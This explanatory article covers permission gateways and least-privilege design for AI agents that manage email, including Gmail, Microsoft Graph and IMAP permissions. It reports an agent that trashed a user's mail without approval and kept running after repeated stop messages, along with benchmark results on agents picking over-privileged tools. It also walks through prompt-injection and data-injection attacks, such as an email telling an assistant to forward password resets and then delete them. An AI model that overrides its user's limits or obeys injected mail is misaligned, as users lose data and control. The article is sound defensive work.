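# Permission gateways for AI agents that manage an email inbox

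## Least privilege and what an email agent is given

A permission gateway for an email agent is a program that sits between an AI agent and a mail account. It holds the account's real credentials and allows or refuses each action the agent attempts. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling software tools. *Agentic Email* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes users whose agents already read all their mail, decide what to ignore, draft some replies for approval and send others without asking.

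Take a person with several thousand unread messages who tells an agent to clear the inbox. Seven kinds of action are at stake.

| Action | What it does | Does clearing an inbox need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Fetches a message or searches the mailbox | Yes |
| Archive | Takes a message out of the inbox and keeps it in the account | Yes |
| Trash | Moves a message to a folder from which the user can recover it for a limited time | Usually |
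| Permanently delete | Erases a message so that the user cannot restore it from the trash | No |
| Draft | Writes a message and leaves it unsent | Rarely |
| Send | Delivers a message to other people | No |
| Change filters or settings | Alters how the account treats mail from then on, for instance by forwarding it elsewhere | No |

An agent can manage an inbox by only reading, archiving and trashing messages. Users have some time to undo a mistaken archive or trash, but they can't reliably recall a sent message, and a forwarding filter keeps copying mail long after the agent has finished. It is therefore sensible to give the agent those three permissions and withhold permanent deletion, sending and changes to settings. Mail providers bundle permissions into scopes or roles, which often separate these actions differently.

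### How an agent comes to do the wrong thing

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a set of tools, and a context. The context is a running text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every tool call so far with its result. A tool call is a request to do one thing, such as fetching a message or moving it to the trash. At each step, the software feeds the whole context to the model, which produces either a tool call or a final answer. If the model produces a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again. Clearing an inbox might take hundreds of these steps.

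The mail tool gets into the account with an access token, a string of characters that the provider issues after the user logs in and consents. The tool attaches the token to every request. The provider checks whether the token covers the request but cannot tell why the agent made it. Kim and colleagues point out that, by default, agents always have full access to all their tools and data, regardless of what has just entered the context.

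An email agent can cause harm without any attacker if it misreads the job. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attacker, has a category for cases where a user authorizes a type of action and the agent applies it to the wrong file, account, date or recipient. For example, an agent with permission to trash newsletters might also trash receipts from the same shop. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing information, found that agents complied less well when constraints were unclear and seldom asked for clarification when a constraint was missing. A user who never mentions permanent deletion therefore can't count on the agent to stop and ask about it.

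There is also some evidence that models choose more powerful tools than a task needs. *FORTIS* (2026) offers models sets of email tools at several levels of privilege. Models chose over-privileged tools at rates ranging from 37% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66% for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 42% and GPT-5.5 at 46%. For most models, nearly every failure was of this kind. The benchmark describes its most powerful email skill as having "unrestricted access to all email operations" and emphasizes the limits of the weakest. More plainly described tools might well produce lower rates, but even half of 37% would be high for a tool that can erase mail.

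An agent can also lose an instruction during a long task. When the task fills the context, which has a maximum length, the software may compact it by replacing the history with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) documents a recurring pattern in which the summary keeps the goal but drops a prohibition, and the agent then does the prohibited thing. In one case, two models received the same degraded summary of a content-moderation task, and both drafted a recommendation to suspend five linked accounts. hy4-preview asked the policy lead for approval, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended the accounts. The choice of model therefore matters, but neither model still had the original rule in its context. An inbox with thousands of messages can easily fill a context, and a lost instruction is the usual explanation for why an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, deleted a user's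 mail in February 2026.

Anyone who knows the user's email address, including an attacker, can put text into the agent's context by sending a message. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads, such as an email, that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. Kim and colleagues trace it to the lack of separation between data and instructions. Ordinary computers can mark a region of memory as data so that the processor will never execute it, but a language model works out its next action from its entire context, which includes both the user's request and the stranger's email. *Agentic Email* repeats an example from the programmer Simon Willison, in which a friendly message asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to a given address and then delete them from the inbox. The attack needs both sending, to steal the reset link, and deleting, to hide the theft.

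An attacker doesn't always need to write an instruction. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from what they call data injection, where the user's own request lets a stranger's data control what the agent does. Suppose a user tells the agent to trash any invoice that a later message replaces. A sender can then mail a false replacement, and the agent will trash the real invoice because it is following the user's request.

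### Three design principles from 1975

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for computer security, including limits on what a program can access. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that developers should deliberately apply these principles to agents. Three of the eight matter most for an agent that manages a mailbox.

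Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Its original purpose was mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, though people now tend to discuss it as a defence against attackers. An agent that can't permanently delete mail won't do so even if it misreads the user, loses an instruction, or reads a malicious email. *Agentic Email* describes a strict version in which one user gives the agent read-only access and no internet connection, and has it write draft replies to a plain text file for a person to review. The agent then can't communicate with the outside, but it is also a much less capable assistant.

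The hard part of least privilege is knowing which permissions a task needs. An ordinary phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent's task can change with the user's next sentence. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that first has to comment on an entry in a software project's issue tracker and then has to summarize it. Commenting requires write access to one comment box, while summarizing requires no write access at all. Similarly, an email user may want the inbox cleared on Monday and a message answered on Tuesday. A fixed rule that allows reading, archiving and trashing would cover Monday's task but prevent the agent from doing Tuesday's, because it applies least privilege more coarsely, to a kind of work rather than to each task.

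The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse everything except what a rule explicitly allows. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that if a list of allowed actions has a gap, the system refuses something legitimate, and somebody complains and fixes it. A gap in a list of forbidden actions lets the system do something dangerous, and in normal use nobody notices. Suppose a gateway forbids "send" and "permanently delete" by name, but the mail provider has another command that erases messages in batches. That gateway would let the batch command through. A gateway that allows only read, archive and trash would refuse it, even if the person who wrote the list had never heard of the command.

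Complete mediation requires checking every request. Zhang and colleagues stress that checking only the first access is not enough. For an email agent, approval of the first trash call shouldn't silently cover the next four hundred. The requirement also applies to every route into the account. If the agent's mail tool goes through a gateway but the agent can also use a browser where the user is logged in to webmail, the gateway checks only part of the agent's access, and its rules protect the account less.

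Least privilege is relatively easy to apply to an email agent that uses a provider's programming interface. Requests to the interface generally identify an operation and the messages it applies to, so a filter can check both. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that rules work badly at the level of clicks and keystrokes, where the same click can mean different things.

### The confused deputy

These principles don't give a gateway a way to determine on whose behalf a request is made. This is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users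 could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing records.

The records were lost even though every check worked. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one applied to which file. The obvious patches were inadequate. Blocking writes to the billing file would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and blocking writes to the whole directory could block legitimate ones. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and could not give it one for the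 billing file without already having one.

An email agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The user's token is its licence, and the sender of a malicious message, who has no authority over the mailbox, can write text that the agent will read. Least privilege would have helped at Tymshare, where the compiler needed one file but had a licence for a whole directory. It helps here too, because an agent without permission to send can't forward the password resets. Tickets don't work as well here. A user who says "clear my inbox" has in effect given the agent a ticket for every message in it. The sender of an email can still try to get the agent to trash something, and the agent's request to do so will look like all its others.

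### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions that result from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model malfunction. This framing is useful because a developer doesn't have to predict whether the trouble will come from a faulty summary or an attacker.

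OWASP gives the example of a personal assistant app that summarizes incoming mail. The app only needs to read mail, but the developer has picked a plug-in that can also send it. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. (In an earlier edition, *LLM08*, the same flaw led only to spam from the user's address.) OWASP identifies three causes and a remedy for each: for excessive functionality, a plug-in that can only read mail; for excessive permissions, a token that only permits reading; and for excessive autonomy, a person who reviews each draft and presses "send". A limit on the rate of sending would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

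The first two causes are easy to confuse. Functionality means the tools the agent has, while permissions determine which requests the provider will accept. If a developer removes the send tool but leaves the agent with a token that permits sending, an agent that can run its own code may be able to send email by using the token directly. This is a good reason for a gateway to hold the real credentials without exposing them to the agent. A read-only token solves the problem for OWASP's summarizer, but it would make the inbox-clearing agent useless because archiving and trashing both change the mailbox.

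OWASP published a new edition of its list in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, with the same three causes, and prompt injection stayed first. Prompt injection would have fallen outside the top ten if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but it is hard to test. Even if prompt injection is rare, an email agent's misreadings and lost instructions are enough to justify most of the same limits.

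### Telling the model and stopping the call

A user can write "never delete anything permanently" in the request, and *AM-Bench* recommends stating permitted operations before handing over a task. This is worth doing, but the instruction is only text in the model's context. It makes permanent deletion less likely, but other text can outweigh it and a summary can drop it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something also gives only a statistical guarantee: if the model correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. A rule in a gateway is code outside the model that compares the requested operation with a list. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was, provided that the code is correct and every request passes through it. However, the rule can't distinguish a worthless newsletter from a signed contract, so how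 the permitted actions are used still depends on the model's judgement.

Commercial agents have so far tended away from least privilege. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. In the commercial products, firm enforcement was often an approval prompt, a request that a person confirm an action before it runs. The only alternative to constant prompts tended to be an AI guardrail, which again leaves the decision to a language model and which users could not always control.

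## The OpenClaw inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to wait for her approval before it touched her inbox, but it trashed her mail without waiting. She described the episode in posts on X on 23 February 2026. Her instruction was text in the model's context, and no filter outside the model enforced it.

### What Yue reported

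Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions by chat. She had tried it for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, where it behaved well, before she gave it her real one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, this was a personal account, and the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts. Yue asked it to review this one too and suggest messages to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to".

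The agent started trashing messages instead. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog and described her screenshot of the chat, which shows the agent running commands through gog, a command-line program for Gmail and other Google services. A comment in one command describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that isn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes there.

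OpenClaw did have an emergency stop, triggered by a message containing only the word "stop". PC Gamer quoted a reply on X telling Yue this, and noted that she had tried several variations but never the word alone. Ordinary code checked for the word, so the stop didn't rely on the model's judgement, but a panicking user had to guess the right wording. Her longer messages presumably went to the model as ordinary input.

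All the direct evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer wondered whether the incident was real. However, OpenClaw's developers changed the stop code almost immediately to recognize some of her exact phrases, so they evidently took her account seriously.

### Context compaction

Yue said that her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. A model's context window is the maximum length of its context, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, as a conversation nears this limit, the software summarizes the older turns, keeps the recent messages intact, and gives the model both at the next step. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it. Automatic compaction is on by default.

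Summarizing older context works badly for a large inbox. Every search result and fetched message adds text to the context, so the user's earlier instructions are soon old enough to be summarized. The toy inbox probably never held enough mail to reach the context limit. If so, weeks of success there only showed how the agent behaved while Yue's exact words were still in its context.

OpenClaw can also have the model save lasting notes to files before compaction. That might have preserved the rule, but the model chooses what to write down.

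Later experiments support the idea that summaries are especially bad at keeping prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gives a plausible reason, which is that an agent can recover its goal and progress by re-reading its files, but a rule from the conversation may exist nowhere else. In its tests, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compaction kept an average of only 17% of user constraints in another set of tests. The rate varies a lot with the test, but neither result is good enough for a rule that protects somebody's mail.

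*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on Yue's case. An agent cleaned up an inbox under a rule that it needed the user's approval to delete anything. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletion. The experiment had 100 sessions, one for each combination of 20 random seeds and five versions of that message.

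| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the user restating the rule | 13 of 100 |

Compaction made a large difference, and restating the rule removed more than half of the violations. But the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions where the rule was back in the context, so the rule's absence can't explain every violation. The agent may have treated "continue" as approval, or the summary may have made deletion look like the agreed plan.

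Yue's own case is also less settled than most retellings suggest. Someone on X asked whether other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, might have missed one, and hadn't figured that part out yet. The archiving job in her other accounts may also have contributed, since a summary that combined the two jobs would have given the agent a reason to act on the new inbox. This is speculation, as Yue's quoted posts don't include the summary.

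When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is only weak evidence against the compaction explanation, because her question restated the rule and a model can easily produce "I remember" from that alone.

### How much mail, and whether she could recover it

Accounts of the damage range from an attempted deletion to the loss of the entire inbox. The best evidence for a number is the agent's reply to Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. A model can miscount its own actions, so this is only a rough guide. TechBriefly (2026) and *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa*, from the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset, put the figure at more than 200, but Yue gave no such number in the posts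 that Willison and the news outlets quoted.

The larger claims about the deletion are less well supported. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported that thousands of messages were deleted, but gave no source for the figure. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reported that her entire inbox was deleted, which doesn't match the screenshot, where the command excluded recent mail and a keep list.

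At the other extreme, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the agent as only attempting to delete mail. The entry relies on a single Business Insider article, and Yue never suggested that the commands had failed. The agent apparently trashed and archived a large number of messages without approval, probably hundreds, but nobody appears to have published an exact count.

Yue could probably have recovered the emails. The visible command and the agent's reply both refer to trashing, and Gmail permanently deletes trashed messages only after 30 days unless the user empties the trash sooner, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*. Archived messages stay in the account. Yue doesn't mention in her quoted posts whether she restored anything.

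She also didn't report which permission the agent held, but the mail tool's documentation offers a clue. OpenClaw's *gogcli* (2026), the page for gog's September 2026 version, lists a Gmail scope (a bundle of permissions) called gmail.modify and two scopes for account settings. The gmail.modify scope covers reading, composing, sending and trashing mail. If Yue had authorized gog with these scopes, her agent could have sent messages in her name and changed her settings, neither of which she needed.

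These scopes don't allow permanent deletion. Google reserves that for a broader scope with full access to the account, and advises developers to request it only if their app must erase mail immediately, bypassing the trash. gog also needs the broader scope for its permanent delete command, and recommends trashing instead. Google's permissions may therefore have stopped the loop from erasing the messages permanently, which it could have done with full access and a different command.

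### Replaying the incident under four filters

The table describes a hypothetical case in which the agent could reach Yue's account only through a gateway, the model behaved as it did in the actual incident, and the gateway worked exactly as its owner intended.

| Filter | Could the agent archive? | Could it trash? | Outcome for Yue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | No | No | Her inbox stays as it was, and she can still get suggestions |
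| Read and archive | Yes | No | Messages may leave the inbox, but none go to the trash |
| Read, archive and trash | Yes | Yes | The same as what happened |
| Read and archive, with approval for trash | Yes | Only after she agrees | She can refuse before any message goes to the trash |

A read-only filter would have prevented all of the damage without getting in Yue's way at that stage, because she had asked for suggestions, which only require reading. Once she approved some of the suggestions, she would have had to either widen the filter or move the messages herself. She would also have needed separate rules for each account, because the agent was legitimately archiving mail elsewhere.

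If the agent had been allowed to archive messages but not trash them, Yue would have had a smaller mess to clean up. The agent archived some messages and trashed others, and if its trash requests had been refused, it might have archived those messages too. None would have been due for permanent deletion after 30 days, but hundreds could still have disappeared from the inbox, and Yue would have had to pick them out from everything she had archived on purpose.

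A filter that permits reading, archiving and trashing suits an ordinary inbox-clearing job, but it would have prevented nothing here because every change the agent reported making was an archive or a trash. Yue's rule was about when the agent could act, while a plain list of permitted actions only limits what it can do. A rate limit could have slowed the loop and given her more time to reach the computer, but the agent would still have archived or trashed the first messages.

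The list would still have been useful against other failures. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* recounts a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unsolicited messages after Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave it access to his iMessage account. A gateway that blocks all outgoing email would prevent the same accident in an inbox.

Only the approval filter comes close to the instruction Yue gave, though it would still have let the agent archive without asking. The approval requirement would have been in the gateway's code, where compaction couldn't remove it. Yue was watching the chat and objected within about a minute, so she would very likely have refused the first request.

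How well user approval works depends on what the user has to approve. The agent was running shell commands, and one command can contain a loop that trashes hundreds of messages. To approve the whole command, the user would have to understand a script, while approving each message separately could mean hundreds of interruptions. The most useful prompt would probably show the number of messages with their senders and subjects, and the gateway would apply the user's answer only to that batch. The answer also has to go directly to the gateway, because if the model asks the question and reports the answer, the safeguard again depends on the model's context.

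### What changed afterwards

OpenClaw's developers responded most clearly to the stop messages. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24-beta.1 added "stop openclaw" and several similar phrases as stop commands, in multiple languages and with trailing punctuation, along with the exact phrase "do not do that". The stable version carried the same change, which makes an accident shorter but doesn't prevent one from starting. Yue's 6:01 message would therefore now end the run. Her 6:02 message, "Stop don't do anything", may still not work, because the software still requires the stop phrase to be the entire message.

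The same notes mention fixes to an existing feature that asks a person to approve any shell command not on an allowed list. OpenClaw therefore had something like the approval filter, although Yue didn't say in her posts whether she had turned it on. The list seems to approve whole programs rather than individual commands. If so, an entry for gog would allow both a harmless search and a mass trashing of emails, and the user would need a more specific rule to treat them differently.

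As a correction, the agent wrote a "hard rule" into MEMORY.md, a file of lasting notes, requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. Tom's Hardware explained that the contents of this file survive compaction, and VelvetShark, a guide to OpenClaw's memory, blames Yue's loss on an instruction that existed only in the conversation. Putting standing rules in a file is good advice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* supports a similar method, in which the software extracts the user's constraints in a separate pass and keeps them fixed in the context. This preserved most of the constraints. But the model can still disobey a rule that is in its context, as it did in 13 of the 100 inbox sessions.

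Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. A better trial would have used a disposable account with enough mail to trigger at least one compaction.

By September 2026, gog offered controls much closer to an action filter. A user can run it in read-only mode, block sending, or allow only specific commands, such as searching and fetching mail. If these restrictions are set as command-line options, an agent that writes its own commands can leave them out. OpenClaw also documents versions of gog with the restrictions built into the program, which makes them harder for the agent to avoid. Even then, an agent that can run any shell command might install an unrestricted copy and look for the stored token, unless a gateway holds the token.

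## What Gmail, Microsoft 365 and IMAP permissions can express

An agent needs three of the seven actions to clear an inbox: reading, archiving and trashing. Gmail, Microsoft 365 and IMAP (an older protocol for reading mail on a server) can't normally grant an app exactly those three. Gmail's permissions also allow sending, and Microsoft's also allow permanent deletion. IMAP comes closest, but only if the owner sets up a second login for the agent.

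Users grant Gmail's scopes on a consent screen. Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to mail in Microsoft 365, has named permissions that work much the same way. In both systems, a developer can request several permissions but can't request one and leave out part of what it covers. IMAP servers may also support access rights that apply folder by folder. *RFC 4314* (Melnikov, 2005) gives each right a letter. The four most relevant here are `r` to open and read a folder, `i` to insert messages, `t` to mark messages as deleted, and `e` to expunge, which erases the marked messages.

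| Action | Gmail scopes that allow it | Graph permissions that allow it | IMAP rights it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | readonly, modify, full access | Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite | `r` |
| Archive | modify, full access | Mail.ReadWrite | `r`, `t`, `e` on the inbox and `i` on the archive folder |
| Trash | modify, full access | Mail.ReadWrite | `r`, `t`, `e` on the inbox and `i` on the trash folder |
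| Permanently delete | full access | Mail.ReadWrite | `r`, `t`, `e` |
| Draft | compose, modify, full access | Mail.ReadWrite | `i` on the drafts folder |
| Send | send, compose, modify, full access | Mail.Send | None, as a separate protocol sends mail |
| Change filters or settings | settings.basic | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | None, as this happens outside IMAP |

Most of the table comes from Google's *Method* pages and Microsoft's *message* pages, which list the permissions that each operation accepts. The entries for reading, Mail.Send and Gmail's settings come from the providers' general descriptions of each permission.

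### Gmail

Gmail archives a message by removing its inbox label. Only two scopes, gmail.modify and full access, allow an agent to change a message's labels or move it to the trash, and both also allow sending. Adding another scope doesn't remove the permission to send, so no combination of scopes lets an agent archive mail without also letting it send mail.

The gmail.labels scope lets an agent manage the labels themselves, for example by creating or renaming one, but not change which messages carry them. Archiving changes a message's labels, so this scope doesn't permit it. OpenWork Labs' *Archive, unarchive, mark read or unread, star or change Gmail message labels*, the documentation for a commercial connector, confirms that archiving requires gmail.modify and that gmail.labels isn't enough.

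A developer could also combine gmail.readonly with gmail.settings.basic and have the agent create filters that archive mail as it arrives. The agent could then archive new mail without permission to send. This is a poor trade-off, because the filters don't archive messages already in the inbox and the agent gains control over filters.

There may be one real exception, a scope called gmail.modify.restricted, which Google mentions for administrators who modify messages for users in their organization. It requires a service account (an identity for a program) with authority to impersonate those users. Google doesn't list it among the scopes that can send, so an organization might be able to use it to archive without sending. But Google's general list of Gmail scopes doesn't describe it, and it wouldn't help someone with an ordinary Gmail account.

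The gmail.modify scope allows sending, but its description hasn't always mentioned this. An apparently older copy of Google's interface file describes the scope as "View and modify but not delete your email", yet lists it among those that can send a draft. Google's current description mentions sending.

Many people would like an agent to draft replies and leave them for a person to send, but gmail.compose, the narrowest general Gmail scope for drafts, also allows sending. Gmail users therefore have to rely on the agent's tools or a gateway to keep the agent from sending them.

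Gmail does better on permanent deletion, which Google reserves for the full-access scope. However, an agent with gmail.modify can still permanently delete a draft without sending it to the trash. It can also delete a label, which removes that label from every message. The messages remain, but a user who has spent years filing mail under "Taxes" and "House" would lose the filing.

The way an agent connects to Gmail also affects which permissions it needs. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, the full-access scope covers any use of IMAP or of SMTP, the protocol for sending mail. A developer who connects an agent over IMAP, perhaps to reuse existing code, therefore needs Gmail's broadest scope, which lets the agent's token send mail and permanently delete messages.

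Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* describes how its reviewers try to keep apps from requesting too much access by asking developers to explain why they need certain scopes. An inbox-clearing agent would still need gmail.modify, because no narrower scope allows archiving. The review covers the app's purpose and has no effect on what the agent does with the scope once it is granted.

### Microsoft Graph

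In Graph, Mail.ReadWrite lets an app read, move and delete messages, but sending requires a separate permission, Mail.Send. A user can therefore let an agent clear an inbox without letting it send mail. Even if the agent gets hold of its own token and runs its own code, the provider will refuse to send. Mail.ReadWrite also covers drafts, so Graph can enforce an arrangement in which the agent writes drafts and a person sends them.

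Mail.ReadWrite is too broad to let a user allow archiving but refuse trashing, or the reverse. In Graph, both actions move a message to a different folder, and Microsoft offers no narrower permission for moving messages. Mail.ReadWrite also allows both ordinary and permanent deletion.

Permanently deleting a message in Graph moves it to a folder called Purges, which Microsoft says Outlook can't open. The server erases the message after a set period unless the organization has placed a hold on the mailbox. Until then, an administrator may be able to recover it, but the user can't. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* (2025) says that Graph doesn't require confirmation or report whether the deletion worked, so its author had to count the items in the Purges folder to find out. An agent that made this call by mistake would get no warning from the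 provider.

Microsoft has also expanded what apps can do with Mail.ReadWrite. It announced that permanent deletion of messages and whole mail folders had become generally available, to fill gaps for developers moving away from the older Exchange Web Services interface. Since the operation for messages uses Mail.ReadWrite, apps that already had that permission presumably became able to erase mail without asking their users again. A gateway with fail-safe defaults would have kept refusing the new operation.

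Mail.ReadWrite currently lets an app rewrite mail that the user has already received. An agent with permission to archive an invoice can therefore also change the bank details in it. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces that from 31 December 2026, an app will need a new permission, Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite, to change the subject, body or recipients of a message that isn't a draft. An administrator must consent to this permission.

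The change doesn't cover drafts. An agent with Mail.ReadWrite will still be able to add a recipient to the user's draft, and the user may then send it without noticing the addition. This is less reliable for an attacker than sending directly, but withholding Mail.Send doesn't remove all of the agent's influence over outgoing mail.

Mailbox settings offer a more direct way to get mail out of the account. An app needs only MailboxSettings.ReadWrite to create an inbox rule, and Microsoft's example is a rule that forwards all mail from a certain sender to somebody else. The permission's description, reproduced on the third-party reference page *MailboxSettings.ReadWrite*, says it doesn't include permission to send mail. That is true in that the app never calls the send operation, but Outlook forwards each matching message for it. Withholding Mail.Send therefore isn't enough to keep mail from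 leaving the account if the app has MailboxSettings.ReadWrite.

A developer called poiuytrez (2021) asked for a finer permission in *Mail.Write permission granularity*, complaining that an app that only creates messages in a mailbox needs Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite and can therefore read everything there. The request received no comments. Gmail has a separate scope, gmail.insert, for adding messages to a mailbox.

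An inbox-clearing agent on Gmail can therefore send mail but can't permanently delete received messages, while on Graph it can permanently delete them but can't send mail. Graph's permissions are probably safer for an agent that reads mail from strangers, because nobody can recall a password-reset link once the agent has forwarded it, whereas an administrator may be able to recover a purged message. Gmail's permissions are better for an agent whose main fault is losing its instructions, as Yue's apparently did.

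### IMAP

Mail programs use IMAP to read and file mail, and send it through a separate SMTP server. The same username and password often work on both servers, so an agent given the password for IMAP can often send mail too. The separation prevents sending if the SMTP server refuses the agent's login, or if a gateway such as Wardgate, a proxy that holds the mail password, doesn't let the agent use SMTP.

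RFC 4314 defines a right to post, `p`, for sending mail to a folder's submission address, but notes that IMAP itself doesn't enforce it.

Archiving a message over IMAP requires the same rights as permanently deleting it. The basic protocol has no move command, so a program copies the message to the archive folder, marks the original as deleted, and expunges it. Marking requires the `t` right and expunging requires `e`, and an agent with both can erase the message without copying it first. Gulbrandsen and Freed's *RFC 6851* (2013) adds a move command, but that command requires the same rights.

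An owner can avoid this by withholding `e`. Suppose the agent has its own login with the following rights on the owner's folders, plus `l`, which lets it see that a folder exists.

| Folder | Rights | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | `r`, `t` | Read messages and mark them as deleted |
| Archive | `i` | Add messages, but not open the folder or remove anything |
| Trash | `i` | The same |

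To archive a message, the agent copies it to the archive folder and marks the original for deletion. The agent can't expunge, so the original stays in the inbox until the owner's mail program expunges it. The copy is safe from the agent, which can't open the archive folder. These rights come very close to permission to read, archive and trash.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. If the agent marks a message for deletion without copying it first, the owner's next expunge will erase the only copy. The right to insert also lets the agent add messages that nobody ever sent. A smaller inconvenience is that without `w`, the right to change most other flags, copied messages lose marks such as "answered". But an agent without `s`, the right to change whether a message counts as read, can read the whole inbox without marking anything as read.

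These access rights also depend on the server, because they are an optional extension and a server may tie several of them together. Melnikov gives the example of a server based on Unix file permissions, where `s`, `w`, `i`, `t` and `e` come as one set, so an account owner couldn't grant `t` without `e`. Granting the old right `d` can also give the agent more access than the owner intended, because servers treat it as including both `t` and `e`. The owner can check which rights the agent has on a folder by logging in as the agent and using the MYRIGHTS command.

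The agent needs the second login because rights belong to users, not programs. If it logs in as the owner, it generally has all the owner's rights, including `a`, which lets it change the access list.

### Roles in Exchange Online

In role-based access control, an administrator grants permissions to named roles and assigns users or programs to them. A hospital might have one role for pharmacists and another for receptionists, and a new receptionist gets the right access by being added to the receptionist role. If receptionists' duties change, the administrator edits the role once instead of editing each person's permissions.

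Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, has roles for applications that run without a signed-in user. Before these roles existed, an administrator who consented to Mail.Read for such an application let it read every mailbox in the organization. Microsoft acknowledged in *Announcing Public Preview of Role Based Access Control for Applications* (2022) that this led to over-privileged applications. Sending was a particular problem because an application with Mail.Send and its own token can send as any user (Microsoft, *Send Outlook messages from another user*).

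Application access policies, an older feature, could already limit an application to chosen mailboxes. But according to Practical 365's *RBAC for Applications Only for Exchange Online*, applications could share a policy only if they used the same permissions on the same mailboxes, so a large organization could quickly reach the maximum number of policies.

Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes the replacement. Each assignment gives an application a role over a set of mailboxes. Suppose a company wants an agent to tidy its support team's mailboxes. The administrator first defines the set of mailboxes, for instance with a filter on an attribute that the support accounts share. The administrator registers the agent's identity in Exchange, assigns it the Application Mail.ReadWrite role for that set, and runs a test command against one mailbox inside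 the set and one outside it. The agent can then read, move and delete the support team's mail, but it can't open the finance director's mailbox or send anything.

This works only if the company has removed the agent's other permissions. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, can also grant Mail.ReadWrite, but its grant covers the whole organization. Exchange allows a request if either system permits it, so a forgotten grant in Entra ID cancels the limit on mailboxes. The test command ignores Entra ID permissions, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. The administrator should therefore also use the agent's application to request a message from a mailbox outside the set and confirm that Exchange refuses.

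The roles are much better at limiting which mailboxes the agent can use than what it can do in them. Microsoft lists 18 application roles, which mostly correspond to existing Graph permissions. An administrator can't copy a role or derive a narrower one from it, so they can't create a version of Mail.ReadWrite without permanent deletion. Two commenters on Microsoft's announcement of Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite asked for that permission to be made available as a role too, because otherwise they couldn't restrict it to particular mailboxes in the same way.

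The application roles also don't help someone who connects a personal agent to a personal Outlook account. They only cover programs that act independently, and that agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user.

### Why roles stay coarse

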